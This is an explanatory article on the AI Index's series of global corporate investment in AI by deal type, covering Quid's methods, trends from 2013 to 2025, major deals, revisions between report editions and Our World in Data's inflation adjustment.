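# Annual global corporate investment in AI, by type of deal

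## What do the figures count, and who compiles them?

Global corporate investment in AI is the total yearly value of deals for AI companies. It includes mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, private investment such as venture capital rounds, and public offerings of shares. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a total of $581.69 billion for 2025.

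"Corporate investment" here means money spent on buying AI companies or stakes in them. The figures include the full price of acquiring an AI software maker, even though that money goes to its former owners and may never fund any AI work. They exclude what companies spend on AI themselves, such as building a data centre or paying their own researchers. The investors include venture funds, private equity firms and governments as well as corporations.

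Quid, an analytics firm formerly called NetBase Quid, identifies the AI companies and supplies the data on their deals. The AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, publishes the investment totals. Our World in Data, a website that charts statistics from other producers, republishes them.

The AI Index is an independent initiative at Stanford HAI that began within Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford HAI describes the April 2026 edition as the ninth. The AI Index's steering committee includes academics and people from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Quid supplies the investment data, and its staff also prepare the notes on method. In its blog post *The 2023 Stanford AI Index Report Reveals Key Industry Trends*, Quid describes itself as both a "Supporting Partner" of the report and a source for it.

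*Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (Our World in Data, 2026) adjusts the figures from Stanford's AI Index for inflation and gives them a plainer title. It credits "Quid via AI Index Report". Because both sources use the same data, similar trends in the two don't independently confirm each other.

### From company profiles to a yearly total

Two Quid employees, Heather English and Hansen Yang, set out the production in an appendix to the economy chapter by Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. It runs roughly like this:

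1. Quid keeps an index of over 8 million company profiles from around the world and updates it weekly. The index takes in private and public companies, subsidiaries, and companies that have gone out of business.
2. Quid attaches deals to the profiles. Its default source is Capital IQ, a commercial financial database. Where Capital IQ lacks a data point, Quid fills the gap from Crunchbase, a database of startups and their funding rounds.
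3. Quid searches the companies' business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Any one of these is enough.
4. The deals of the matching companies, summed by type and year, make up the series.

Quid also sells search tools that use a language model, but it lists the plain keyword query for this series. The appendix includes no later step in which a person judges how much of a company's business is AI, and no rule for counting only part of a deal.

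If a search returns more than 7,000 companies, Quid keeps the 7,000 most relevant. Read literally, this limit applies only to the maps Quid draws of companies with similar descriptions. It would be strange if it also applied to the totals, because the 2026 edition has 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025 alone, so a limit of 7,000 for the whole period would be reached within a few years.

Deals with undisclosed amounts leave a gap in the figures. According to Kariuki's appendix, some data are unavailable because the parties did not disclose the investors' names or the amounts. Stanford HAI lists 324 of the 5,505 private investment events in 2025, or about 6%, as having no disclosed size, and the share was the same in 2024. These events evidently count as zero in the total, because dividing 2025's $344.66 billion of private investment by the 5,181 events of known size gives $66.52 million,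 exactly the average that Stanford HAI publishes. The amount invested in the other 324 is unknown, though very large rounds seldom stay secret. No such count is available for the other three deal types.

The appendix to the 2026 edition shows no change in method. Stanford HAI repeats the 2025 description almost word for word, with the same databases, search terms and definitions, and moves the date range forward by a year. *AI Specialization for Pathways of Economic Diversification* (2021) already used Capital IQ by default, Crunchbase to fill the gaps, and the same four search terms, according to its data appendix. The list of companies can still change, because the company profiles in the databases change every week.

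Our World in Data and Quid disagree about whether the series includes publicly traded companies. Our World in Data says that it covers only privately held AI companies. Quid's index includes public companies, and the AI Index has long counted deals for them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox and Capgemini's purchase of Altran among the high-profile AI acquisitions of 2020, and both Mellanox and Altran were publicly traded when they were bought. Our World in Data may have meant that the series excludes the internal spending of large listed technology companies, which is true. Quid's own account is the better guide to whose deals it counts.

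### The four deal types

Quid defines three of the deal types. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 appendix defines public offerings, so the definition here comes from Our World in Data.

- A merger or acquisition is a deal in which a buyer takes more than 50% of the existing ownership of a company, an asset or a business division.
- A minority stake is a deal in which a buyer takes less than 50% of the existing ownership.
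- Private investment is a private sale of newly issued securities, either shares or debt, by a company to a selected investor or group of investors.
- A public offering is a sale of shares or other financial instruments to the public in order to raise capital.

(A purchase of exactly half falls through the crack between the first two definitions.)

Private investment is set apart by whether the shares are new or already belong to someone, not by the percentage the buyer ends up owning. Quid notes that investors in a private sale often take less than 50%, but that a deal in which they take control, called a majority investment, still counts as private investment.

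Suppose a company is worth $40 million and has 100 shares. An investor pays the company $10 million for 25 new shares. The investor then holds 25 of 125 shares, or 20%, and the company has $10 million to spend on staff and computers. Alternatively, the investor pays the founder $8 million for 20 of the original 100 shares. The investor again holds 20%, but the founder receives the money and the company gets none of it. Under Quid's definitions, the sale of new shares is a private investment and the founder's sale is a minority stake.

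The total includes both money paid to AI companies and money paid to their previous owners. In 2025, private investment came to $344.66 billion, and mergers and acquisitions, where the sellers receive the price, came to $214.44 billion. A public offering can raise money for both the company and its early investors if those investors sell some of their holdings alongside the company's new shares.

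Private investment also includes debt. If a company issues $1 billion of debt to a few selected lenders, that is a private sale of new securities, so it counts under the definition just as $1 billion of new shares would, even though the company has to repay the lenders. Stanford HAI does not publish separate figures for shares and debt.

### The $1.5 million threshold

Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both mention a minimum of $1.5 million but word it differently. Stanford HAI applies it to companies, and its private investment figures cover AI companies that have received over $1.5 million in funding since 2013. Our World in Data defines private investment as "investment in AI companies of more than $1.5 million", which sounds like a minimum size for each deal. Its description of a related series, *Newly founded AI companies* (2026), also suggests a minimum per deal, as it refers to companies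 that received "an investment of more than $1.5 million".

The two readings produce different totals for an ordinary startup that raises, say, $1 million in 2016 and $5 million in 2019. Under the AI Index's rule, both rounds count because the company has passed the threshold. If the minimum applied to each deal, only the 2019 round would count.

The AI Index's version is almost certainly the right one, because it comes from the side that compiles the data and Quid has described its thresholds this way for years. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Quid's Daria Mehra described a search for startups that had received more than $400,000 over the last ten years, and the 2021 edition of the AI Index used the same lower threshold.

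The 2026 chapter uses a start date of 2013, but Stanford HAI's appendix to the same edition gives the period as "the past 10 years" and dates it from January 2015 to December 2025, which is eleven years. It is also unclear which deals the threshold covers. The chapter introduces it only for the detailed pages on private investment, which suggests that it doesn't apply to the overall total. But private investment is $344.66 billion both within the overall total and on the detailed pages, so either the threshold applies in both places or it makes no visible difference. For acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, the appendix lists a separate set of companies with no minimum.

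The threshold has little effect on the dollar totals, though it matters more for counts of companies. A thousand missing rounds of $1 million each would come to $1 billion, or 0.3% of private investment in 2025.

### Sorting real deals

Most large deals are easy to classify. Microsoft bought Nuance, a maker of speech-recognition software, for $19.8 billion. This is an acquisition because Microsoft bought all of the existing shares, and the money went to Nuance's shareholders. Only the year is unclear, because Microsoft announced the purchase in 2021 and completed it in 2022, and Quid's appendix has no rule for which year such a deal belongs to.

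OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 is private investment because the company raised the money from selected investors, and Stanford HAI cites it as an example in its pages on private investment. If Quid entered the full amount, the round makes up nearly 12% of total private investment in AI that year. CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, made a public offering in the same month when it listed its shares on the stock market. The amount to count is the $1.5 billion the company raised, not its $23 billion valuation at the listing.

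Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that labels training data, is much harder to classify. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion and reportedly received 49% of Scale in nonvoting shares, according to Fortune's *why meta hired scale ai ceo alexandr wang* (2025). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) instead gives the price as around $15 billion in cash, and Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Scale, gives $14.35 billion.

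Meta's investment in Scale is private investment under Quid's definition if the money went to Scale in exchange for new shares. Meta holds less than half of Scale, and both Axios and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe its holding as a minority. But Quid's definition of a minority stake requires a purchase of *existing* ownership, and Meta does not seem to have made one. Bort (2025) reported in *New details emerge on Meta's $14.3B deal for Scale*, citing Bloomberg's sources, that Meta was not buying shares from existing shareholders, who would receive dividends instead. Wilson Sonsini similarly says that Scale distributes proceeds from Meta's investment to its shareholders and vested equity holders, who keep their shares.

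Issuing new shares on this scale would be a drastic step. To give a new investor a 49% stake, a company has to issue about 96 new shares for every 100 that already exist.

In economic terms, though, the deal looks more like a purchase of existing shares. If Scale passed the whole sum on to its earlier owners, and Meta took no part in the payout, the result is the same as if those owners had sold Meta 49% of their shares directly. They have $14.3 billion and 51% of the company, Meta has 49%, and Scale has no more cash than it started with. The reported valuation of more than $29 billion fits this reading, since $14.3 billion divided by 0.49 is $29.2 billion for the business without Meta's cash. If Scale had kept the money, the $29.2 billion would have included that cash, implying a value of only about $14.9 billion for the business itself. Wilson Sonsini does not specify how much of the money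 Scale paid out, so the deal could have been partly a purchase of existing shares and partly new investment in Scale.

The AI Index does not publish Quid's classification of the 2025 deals, so it is not known how Quid recorded the Scale deal. The 2026 edition has a timeline of the year's events with tags such as "funding" and "acquisition", but it omits the Scale deal, and the tags would be a poor guide to Quid's classification. In the 2025 edition's timeline, for example, Kariuki uses the tag "Acquisition" for Microsoft's $650 million payment to license the models of the startup Inflection AI and hire most of its staff. A licence transfers no ownership, so that payment fits none of the four types as Quid defines them.

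How Quid classified the $14.3 billion Scale deal affects the 2025 breakdown by type but not the overall total. If Quid counted the deal as private investment, it makes up about 4% of that type. If Quid counted it as a minority stake, it makes up about 63% of the $22.6 billion recorded that year for minority stakes and public offerings combined.

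## How did each type of deal change from 2013 to 2025?

The total value of AI deals grew about fortyfold, from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $581.69 billion in 2025. It grew by an average of 39% a year up to 2019, more than tripled in the next two years, fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, and then almost tripled by 2025. The table uses the series in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, in billions of current US dollars.

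| Year | Total | Change on previous year | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions | Minority stakes and public offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.57 | – | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 19.04 | +31% | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 25.43 | +34% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 33.82 | +33% | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 53.72 | +59% | 25.72 | 24.68 | 3.32 |
| 2018 | 79.62 | +48% | 43.10 | 21.89 | 14.63 |
| 2019 | 103.27 | +30% | 58.18 | 36.43 | 8.66 |
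| 2020 | 221.87 | +115% | 73.79 | 39.83 | 108.25 |
| 2021 | 360.73 | +63% | 145.40 | 175.36 | 39.97 |
| 2022 | 253.25 | −30% | 113.01 | 121.39 | 18.85 |
| 2023 | 201.00 | −21% | 104.34 | 82.26 | 14.40 |
| 2024 | 253.02 | +26% | 151.48 | 92.19 | 9.35 |
| 2025 | 581.69 | +130% | 344.66 | 214.44 | 22.59 |

The last column is the total minus private investment and acquisitions. Stanford HAI's chart has no labels for the individual types before 2017.

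### Growth to 2019, and the odd year of 2020

In 2017 private investment and acquisitions were almost equal, at about $25 billion each. By 2019 private investment had more than doubled, while acquisitions had dipped and then risen to about one and a half times their 2017 level. Minority stakes and public offerings were small.

The total more than doubled in 2020. Minority stakes and public offerings accounted for $99.6 billion of the increase, and private investment and acquisitions for $19 billion. Going by the labels on the chart, minority stakes appear to have been $88.19 billion that year, which leaves $20.06 billion for public offerings. Minority stakes fell back below $3 billion in 2021.

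It is unclear which purchases make up the $88 billion. Neither Kariuki nor Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) names any of them, although both chart the same spike. Our World in Data warns that single large deals can cause spikes, and that is the most likely explanation, but a few takeovers recorded under the wrong deal type would have the same effect.

These stakes raised the total's growth rate in 2020 and lowered it in 2021. If minority stakes and public offerings had stayed at their 2019 level, the total would have risen by 18% in 2020, to about $122 billion, instead of by 115%. It would then have nearly tripled in 2021, instead of rising by 63%.

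### The 2021 peak

Total investment rose by $138.9 billion in 2021. Acquisitions more than quadrupled, rising by $135.5 billion, and private investment rose by $71.6 billion. Minority stakes and public offerings together fell by $68.3 billion. That drop appears to have come entirely from minority stakes, with public offerings rising from about $20 billion to about $37 billion.

Private investment grew mainly because the rounds got bigger. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes figures from the AI Index's 2022 edition: AI companies raised $500 million or more in only four rounds in 2020 but in 15 rounds in 2021, and the average deal was 81.1% larger. According to Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022), the number of newly funded AI companies meanwhile slipped from 762 to 746, after 1,051 in 2019. (Quid has added companies to its database since then, so the counts would be higher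 today.)

The increase in acquisitions is harder to explain. VentureBeat cites as examples Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, which Microsoft announced at $19.7 billion including net debt, and PayPal's $2.7 billion purchase of Paidy, a Japanese service that lets shoppers pay later. Together they total $22.4 billion, or about 17% of the increase, but only if Quid counted the Nuance deal in 2021 rather than 2022.

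One possible explanation is that 2021 was a good year for deals of almost every kind. Data firms' counts differ somewhat, but takeovers in all industries came to nearly $6 trillion worldwide, about 60% more than in 2020, and venture funding roughly doubled. Our World in Data notes that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the AI investment series for reasons not specific to AI. The main Western central banks held their rates near zero in 2021. Low rates make it cheap to borrow for a takeover. They also raise the present value of profits expected many years ahead, which helps startups because most have no nearer profits to offer.

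Private investment in AI fits this explanation well. It rose by 97%, about as much as venture funding in general, so the increase doesn't imply that investors had come to favor AI over other sectors.

The general boom in takeovers explains only part of the rise in AI acquisitions. If they had grown by 60% like other takeovers, they would have reached about $64 billion in 2021. They reached $175 billion, about $110 billion more. Either buyers turned to AI companies in particular, or a few very large deals happened to fall in that year. It is hard to tell which without Quid's list of deals.

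The boom in stock market listings accounted for even less of the increase in total investment. Public offerings of AI companies rose by about $17 billion, an eighth of that increase.

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, total investment fell by $159.7 billion. Acquisitions accounted for $93.1 billion of the decline, private investment for $41.1 billion, and the other two types for $25.6 billion. All four types fell in 2022. In 2023, private investment fell by another 8% and acquisitions by another 32%.

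The decline in AI investment after 2021 coincided with rising interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Between 2021 and 2023, acquisitions of AI companies fell by 53%, in line with takeovers worldwide, which roughly halved. Private investment in AI held up better than venture funding in general, falling by 28% while venture funding more than halved.

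Much of that resilience came from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Stanford HAI reports in the 2024 edition that private funding for generative AI grew nearly ninefold in 2023, to $25.2 billion.

Total investment fell in 2023 even though generative AI funding grew ninefold, because generative AI was still only about a quarter of private investment and roughly an eighth of the total. In the 2024 edition's figures, generative AI funding rose by about $22 billion that year while private investment as a whole fell by $7.4 billion, so funding for all other AI companies must have dropped by around $30 billion, or 30%. The drop was most visible in middle-sized rounds, with the number between $100 million and $500 million falling from 187 to 120. The number of newly funded AI companies still rose by 40.6%, to 1,812.

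Acquisitions then fell by a further $39.1 billion in the reference series. Funding rounds for generative AI companies don't offset this fall, because they are counted as a different type of deal.

### The recovery and the record of 2025

In 2024 the total rose by $52.0 billion, returning almost exactly to its 2022 level. Private investment accounted for $47.1 billion of the increase, and large rounds again contributed. Kariuki counts 15 rounds above $1 billion in 2024, up from nine in 2023.

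The total then more than doubled in 2025, rising by $328.7 billion. Private investment added $193.2 billion, acquisitions added $122.3 billion, and minority stakes and public offerings together added $13.2 billion.

Acquisitions were the largest type of deal at the 2021 peak, at 49% of the total. By the record year of 2025, they had grown in dollars but fallen to 37% of the total, while private investment made up 59%. Private investment accounted for $199 billion of the $221 billion difference between the two years' totals. US consumer prices, which Our World in Data uses to adjust for inflation, rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025. In constant 2021 dollars, the 2025 total is worth roughly $490 billion, still over a third more than the 2021 total.

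According to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), private investment added the most money but did not grow fastest. It grew by 127.5%, compared with 132.6% for acquisitions and 142%, from a small base, for minority stakes and public offerings combined. Private investment's share of the total slipped from 59.9% to 59.3%. The report's summary of the chapter is therefore wrong to say that private investment "grew fastest".

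#### How concentrated was private investment?

Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private rounds in 2025, of which 28, or about one in 200, were above $1 billion. The largest it mentions is OpenAI's $40 billion round, which made up about 12% of private AI investment that year. The others include $13 billion for Anthropic, $2.3 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, and $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers.

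These four rounds total $57.3 billion. The other 24 were worth over $1 billion each, so the 28 rounds together raised at least $81 billion, or 24% of private investment. The true share is probably much higher. Stanford HAI publishes only the number of rounds in each size band, and if every smaller round was the minimum size for its band, the 28 would make up 82%. The report's statement that most of the money comes from a small number of deals is plausible, but the published bands are too wide to prove it.

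Private investment grew more broadly than this concentration suggests. It would have doubled even without OpenAI's $40 billion. The number of rounds rose by 56% and their average size by 46%, so the number of rounds contributed slightly more to the increase than their size did, unlike in 2021.

The growth was concentrated in the US and in generative AI, though. Private investment in US companies rose by 160.2% to $285.9 billion, accounting for about 91% of the worldwide increase of $193.2 billion. Investment rose by 32.2% in China and 7.2% in Europe. Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion worldwide, more than three times as much as in 2024, so they accounted for at least $114 billion of the worldwide increase.

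#### Which acquisitions could explain the jump?

The AI Index does not list the deals behind the $214.44 billion of acquisitions, so the deals named here may not be included in that total. The 2026 edition's timeline of the year includes OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io, a hardware startup founded by the designer Jony Ive, and Alphabet's agreement to buy Intersect, an energy and data centre developer, for $4.75 billion plus debt. It also lists ServiceNow's purchase of Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for office workers, but gives no price. Together, the two priced deals equal only about 9% of the increase in acquisitions. Alphabet announced the Intersect deal on December 22, so it would count towards 2026 if Quid dates deals by their completion.

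Several much larger technology takeovers are missing from that timeline. The chip-design software company Synopsys completed its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, an engineering software company, in July 2025. Google agreed in March to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, and in October a group including BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Together, these deals would account for most of the $122.3 billion increase if Quid counted them all in 2025. None of the three targets is mainly an AI company, but one mention of AI in a company's description is enough for Quid's search to include it.

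### The largest deals of 2026 so far

The largest deals and listings of 2026 totaled about $440 billion by late November, three quarters of the total for all of 2025. That figure excludes SpaceX's merger with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which might be the largest deal of all.

In March, OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), three times the size of its record 2025 round. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026). *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) puts venture funding across all industries at a record $510 billion worldwide for the first six months. The pace seems to have slowed in the third quarter, when the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to *AI megadeals drive venture capital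 to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026).

Among acquisitions, SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, describes the deal as all-stock, and Jin (2026), in *Крупнейшая сделка на рынке ИИ после крупнейшего в мире IPO*, reports that it was completed in August. SpaceX had already merged with xAI in February. News reports at the time put xAI's value in that deal at $250 billion, which alone would exceed all the acquisitions of 2025. The deal would count as a merger under Quid's definitions, but it brought little or no new money into AI, because Musk controlled both companies and xAI's owners took SpaceX shares.

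Public offerings have changed the most. They and minority stakes together came to only $22.59 billion in 2025, but two listings in 2026 raised about $167 billion. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option on extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Quid would include the whole amount if its search picks up SpaceX as an AI company, which seems likely after the merger with xAI, even though SpaceX also builds rockets.

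Anthropic followed in November with an offering of just over $81 billion. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest. At $83 a share, about $2 billion of the proceeds therefore went to those shareholders.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock at the offering price. Under Quid's definitions, this is private investment because it is a sale to selected investors, even though it accompanied a public offering. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027.

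## Why do different editions give different totals for the same year?

Each edition of the AI Index republishes the whole series, often with different figures for past years than the edition before. The total for 2020, for example, has ranged from $67.85 billion to $221.87 billion before any adjustment for inflation. Our World in Data then makes that adjustment, which changes the figures again.

The table shows the total for each year in every edition since 2021, in billions of current US dollars.

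| Year | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67.85 | 119.54 | 146.74 | 202.49 | 221.87 | 221.87 |
| 2021 | – | 176.47 | 276.14 | 337.40 | 360.73 | 360.73 |
| 2022 | – | – | 189.59 | 234.95 | 253.25 | 253.25 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 189.16 | 201.00 | 201.00 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 252.33 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | 581.69 |

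### The early editions

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) already had a chart of the four deal types, with data for 2019 running only to October. Its text gives shares rather than amounts, with private investment making up about half of the money in 2019 but 92% of the deals. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019) gives the amounts as $37 billion of startup investment, $34 billion of acquisitions, $5 billion of public offerings and $2 billion of minority stakes, which total $78 billion.

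There was no 2020 edition. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), the total for 2019 was only $48.85 billion, even though the data now covered the full year. The figure for acquisitions had dropped from $34 billion to $8.54 billion, for reasons that are unclear. The 2019 total has since risen again, to $95.57 billion in the 2023 edition and $103.27 billion in the 2026 edition.

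At least one large deal is also no longer in the series. In the 2019 edition, Stanford HAI attributed a spike in 2014 to the Chinese online retailer Alibaba's stock market listing, which raised about $25 billion. The 2014 total still appears to be $29.17 billion in the chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). Since the 2023 edition, it has been $19.04 billion, which is too small to include the listing.

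### Why the figures for past years change

The official explanation, given in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), is that Quid "continuously broadens the set of companies for which it tracks data", so the amounts for some years are larger than in previous reports. Quid's database held 3.6 million company profiles at the time of the 2021 edition, over 6 million a year later and over 8 million by the 2023 edition. When Quid adds a company, it also adds the company's old deals. This backfilling raises the totals for past years. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025) gives the same explanation.

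Backfilling fits the changes in private investment well. For 2021, Stanford HAI counted 2,959 private rounds in the 2022 edition and 4,020 in the 2023 edition. Of the 1,061 extra rounds, 731 were under $50 million and another 203 were of undisclosed size. The number of newly funded companies in 2021 more than doubled, from 746 to 1,669. A growing database would be expected to add small, obscure companies. The extra rounds raised total private investment for 2021 from $93.54 billion to $125.36 billion.

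But most of the added money was in other types of deal. The total for 2020 has risen by $154.0 billion since the 2021 edition:

- Minority stakes and public offerings together went from $6.7 billion to $108.3 billion, an increase of $101.6 billion.
- Private investment went from $42.2 billion to $73.8 billion.
- Acquisitions went from $18.9 billion to $39.8 billion.

The 2020 total for minority stakes appears to be $46.06 billion in the 2023 edition, $86.42 billion in the 2024 edition and $88.19 billion in the 2025 edition. The increase of about $40 billion between the 2023 and 2024 editions more likely came from a few large deals, newly added or newly classified as minority stakes, than from thousands of small startups. Investors seldom buy existing shares in small startups on that scale.

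Acquisitions account for most of the revisions to the 2021 and 2022 totals. Since the 2023 edition, the 2021 total has risen by $84.6 billion, including $55.7 billion from acquisitions, and the 2022 total has risen by $63.7 billion, including $38.0 billion from acquisitions. The 2022 figure for acquisitions rose from $83.35 billion to $117.16 billion and then to $121.39 billion.

These revisions changed which type of deal was largest in 2021. Private investment was the largest in the 2022 and 2023 editions, but acquisitions are the largest in the 2026 edition, by $30 billion.

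#### Deals that moved to another year

Some deals also seem to have moved from one year to the next. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI named Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance and NortonLifeLock's $8.0 billion purchase of Avast among the acquisitions behind the growth in 2021. In the 2023 edition, it listed both among the five largest acquisitions of 2022. The buyers had announced the deals in 2021 and completed them in 2022.

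Quid may therefore record a deal when the buyer announces it, then move it to the year in which it closes. Or it may have counted the two deals in both years. Quid counted Nuance towards 2022 in the 2023 edition and probably still does.

If both deals did move, that took $27.8 billion out of the 2021 total for acquisitions. But the total rose from $72.03 billion to $119.66 billion between the two editions, so Quid must have added about $75 billion of other acquisitions for that year.

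### Will the total for 2025 change?

Totals for the same year probably don't differ much between editions, judging by the most recent revisions. The table compares each year's first published total with the figure in the next edition.

| Year | First published total ($ billion) | Total in the next edition ($ billion) | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67.85 | 119.54 | +76% |
| 2021 | 176.47 | 276.14 | +56% |
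| 2022 | 189.59 | 234.95 | +24% |
| 2023 | 189.16 | 201.00 | +6% |
| 2024 | 252.33 | 253.02 | +0.3% |

A revision of 0.3% would add less than $2 billion to the 2025 total, a 6% revision would add about $36 billion, and a 24% revision about $139 billion. The trend is encouraging, but it is based on only five revisions.

Totals for older years have changed even less. Those for 2013 to 2018 are identical in the 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, and the 2026 edition changed no totals for years before 2024. The compilers seem to have carried the old figures over without recalculating them, since the totals match to the nearest $10 million. The old figures may therefore be incomplete. A company that Quid added in 2025 might have raised money in 2016 or 2022, so a fresh search of the database should change the old totals at least slightly. If the compilers rerun the search for all years, any of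 the totals could change, including 2025's.

The total for 2025 could also fall. Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz and the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers had not closed by the end of 2025. If Quid counted them in 2025 and later moves them to the following year, as it seems to have done with Nuance, the 2025 total would drop by $72 billion.

### How mixing editions hides the fall after 2021

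Investment fell by 19.5% between 2022 and 2023, from $234.95 billion to $189.16 billion, according to the 2024 edition, which contains both years. An earlier edition had first published the 2022 total as $189.59 billion, so investment looks flat if you compare the first published totals for each year.

The problem gets worse over a longer period. A series made from the headline total in each new edition would run 67.85, 176.47, 189.59, 189.16, 252.33 and 581.69 from 2020 to 2025. This series misses the 2021 peak and the slump after it. It rises 7% in 2022, although every edition that covers both 2021 and 2022 shows a fall of about 30%.

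Growth rates calculated within a single edition usually change less between editions than the totals do. Investment fell in 2022 by 31.3% according to the 2023 edition, 30.4% according to the 2024 edition and 29.8% according to the 2025 edition. Over the same three editions, the reported total for 2022 rose by 34%. The rate barely changed because the reported total for 2021 rose by almost as much, 31%.

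This doesn't work when one of the two years changes much more than the other. Growth in 2021 was 48% in the 2022 edition, 88% in the 2023 edition, 67% in the 2024 edition and 63% in the 2025 edition. Growth in 2020 was 39% in the 2021 edition and is 115% now. The growth rates for both years depend on the 2020 total, which includes unexplained minority stakes, so neither is very reliable.

### Our World in Data's inflation adjustment

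Our World in Data converts the amounts to constant 2021 dollars, using the US consumer price index (CPI) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each year it takes the average of the monthly index values. The formula is:

Amount in 2021 dollars = amount in current dollars × (average CPI in 2021 ÷ average CPI in the year of the deal)

The average index was 270.970 in 2021, 313.689 in 2024 and 321.943 in 2025. (The 2025 average covers eleven months, because a government shutdown prevented the collection of October's prices.) The last two totals in the 2026 edition therefore convert as follows:

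- For 2024, $253.02 billion × 270.970 ÷ 313.689 = $218.6 billion.
- For 2025, $581.69 billion × 270.970 ÷ 321.943 = $489.6 billion.

The inflation adjustment leaves the 2021 total unchanged, raises earlier totals and lowers later ones, so growth looks slower and falls look steeper. The 2025 increase is 124% instead of 130%, and the 2022 fall is 35% instead of 30%. Since 2013, the total has grown about 29-fold in constant dollars, compared with 40-fold in current dollars.

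Inflation adjustments and revisions can also cancel out, making different totals look nearly the same. The current total for 2022 is $234.5 billion in constant 2021 dollars, while the 2024 edition gives $234.95 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, the two totals are $18 billion apart.

The consumer price index (CPI) is an odd measure for this purpose because it tracks what households buy. Our World in Data would prefer an index of the prices of what these investments bought, but says no comprehensive one exists. Some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper, so such an index might look very different from the CPI. Adjusting for the CPI does capture the opportunity cost, meaning what else the money could have bought. The constant-dollar series can therefore show that investors gave up more than twice as much general purchasing power in 2025 as in 2024, but not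 how much more computing power or research they got for it.

Our World in Data has long made this adjustment but used to label it less clearly. An older version of its chart page, *Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type* (2023), gives the unit only as "US dollars", although its notes discuss the adjustment at length. The current version gives the unit as "constant 2021 US$".

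The chart's title and description have changed too, although it still measures the same thing. The older description listed the four deal types but not what the data excluded. By November 2025, Our World in Data described the data as "corporate-finance transactions" and said it excluded companies' internal spending. By April 2026, the chart had its current title, which replaces "corporate investment" with "external corporate deals".

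### How to cite a figure

A clear citation names the edition, the year and the kind of dollars, as in "$253.25 billion in 2022, in current US dollars (AI Index, 2026 edition)". For a figure from Our World in Data, the edition is the year printed after "AI Index Report" in the chart's source line. A comparison between two years needs both figures to come from the same edition and be in the same kind of dollars.

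## How well do the totals measure money going into AI?

The totals are only a rough measure of money going into AI. They include payments to former shareholders and the full purchase price of companies that do little AI work, but not companies' internal spending. News coverage often obscures these limits, as when Quartz described the total in the 2023 edition as what "was spent".

### Which companies count as AI companies?

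In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI listed the five largest deals of each type for 2022. The table shows all five acquisitions, all five private investments and the two largest minority stakes.

| Company | Main business | Type of deal | Value ($ billion) | Stock exchange at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuance | Speech recognition | Acquisition | 19.80 | Nasdaq |
| Citrix | Remote access to office computers | Acquisition | 17.18 | Nasdaq |
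| Avast | Antivirus software | Acquisition | 8.02 | London |
| AspenTech | Software for industrial plants | Acquisition | 6.34 | Nasdaq |
| Vivint Smart Home | Home security | Acquisition | 5.54 | New York |
| Aveva | Industrial software | Minority stake | 4.68 | London |
| Grupo Sura | Insurance and finance | Minority stake | 1.48 | Colombia |
| GAC Aion | Electric cars | Private investment | 2.54 | None |
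| Idience | Cancer drugs | Private investment | 2.15 | None |
| Uali | Drone inspections | Private investment | 1.50 | None |
| Anduril | Defense technology | Private investment | 1.50 | None |
| Celonis | Business software | Private investment | 1.22 | None |

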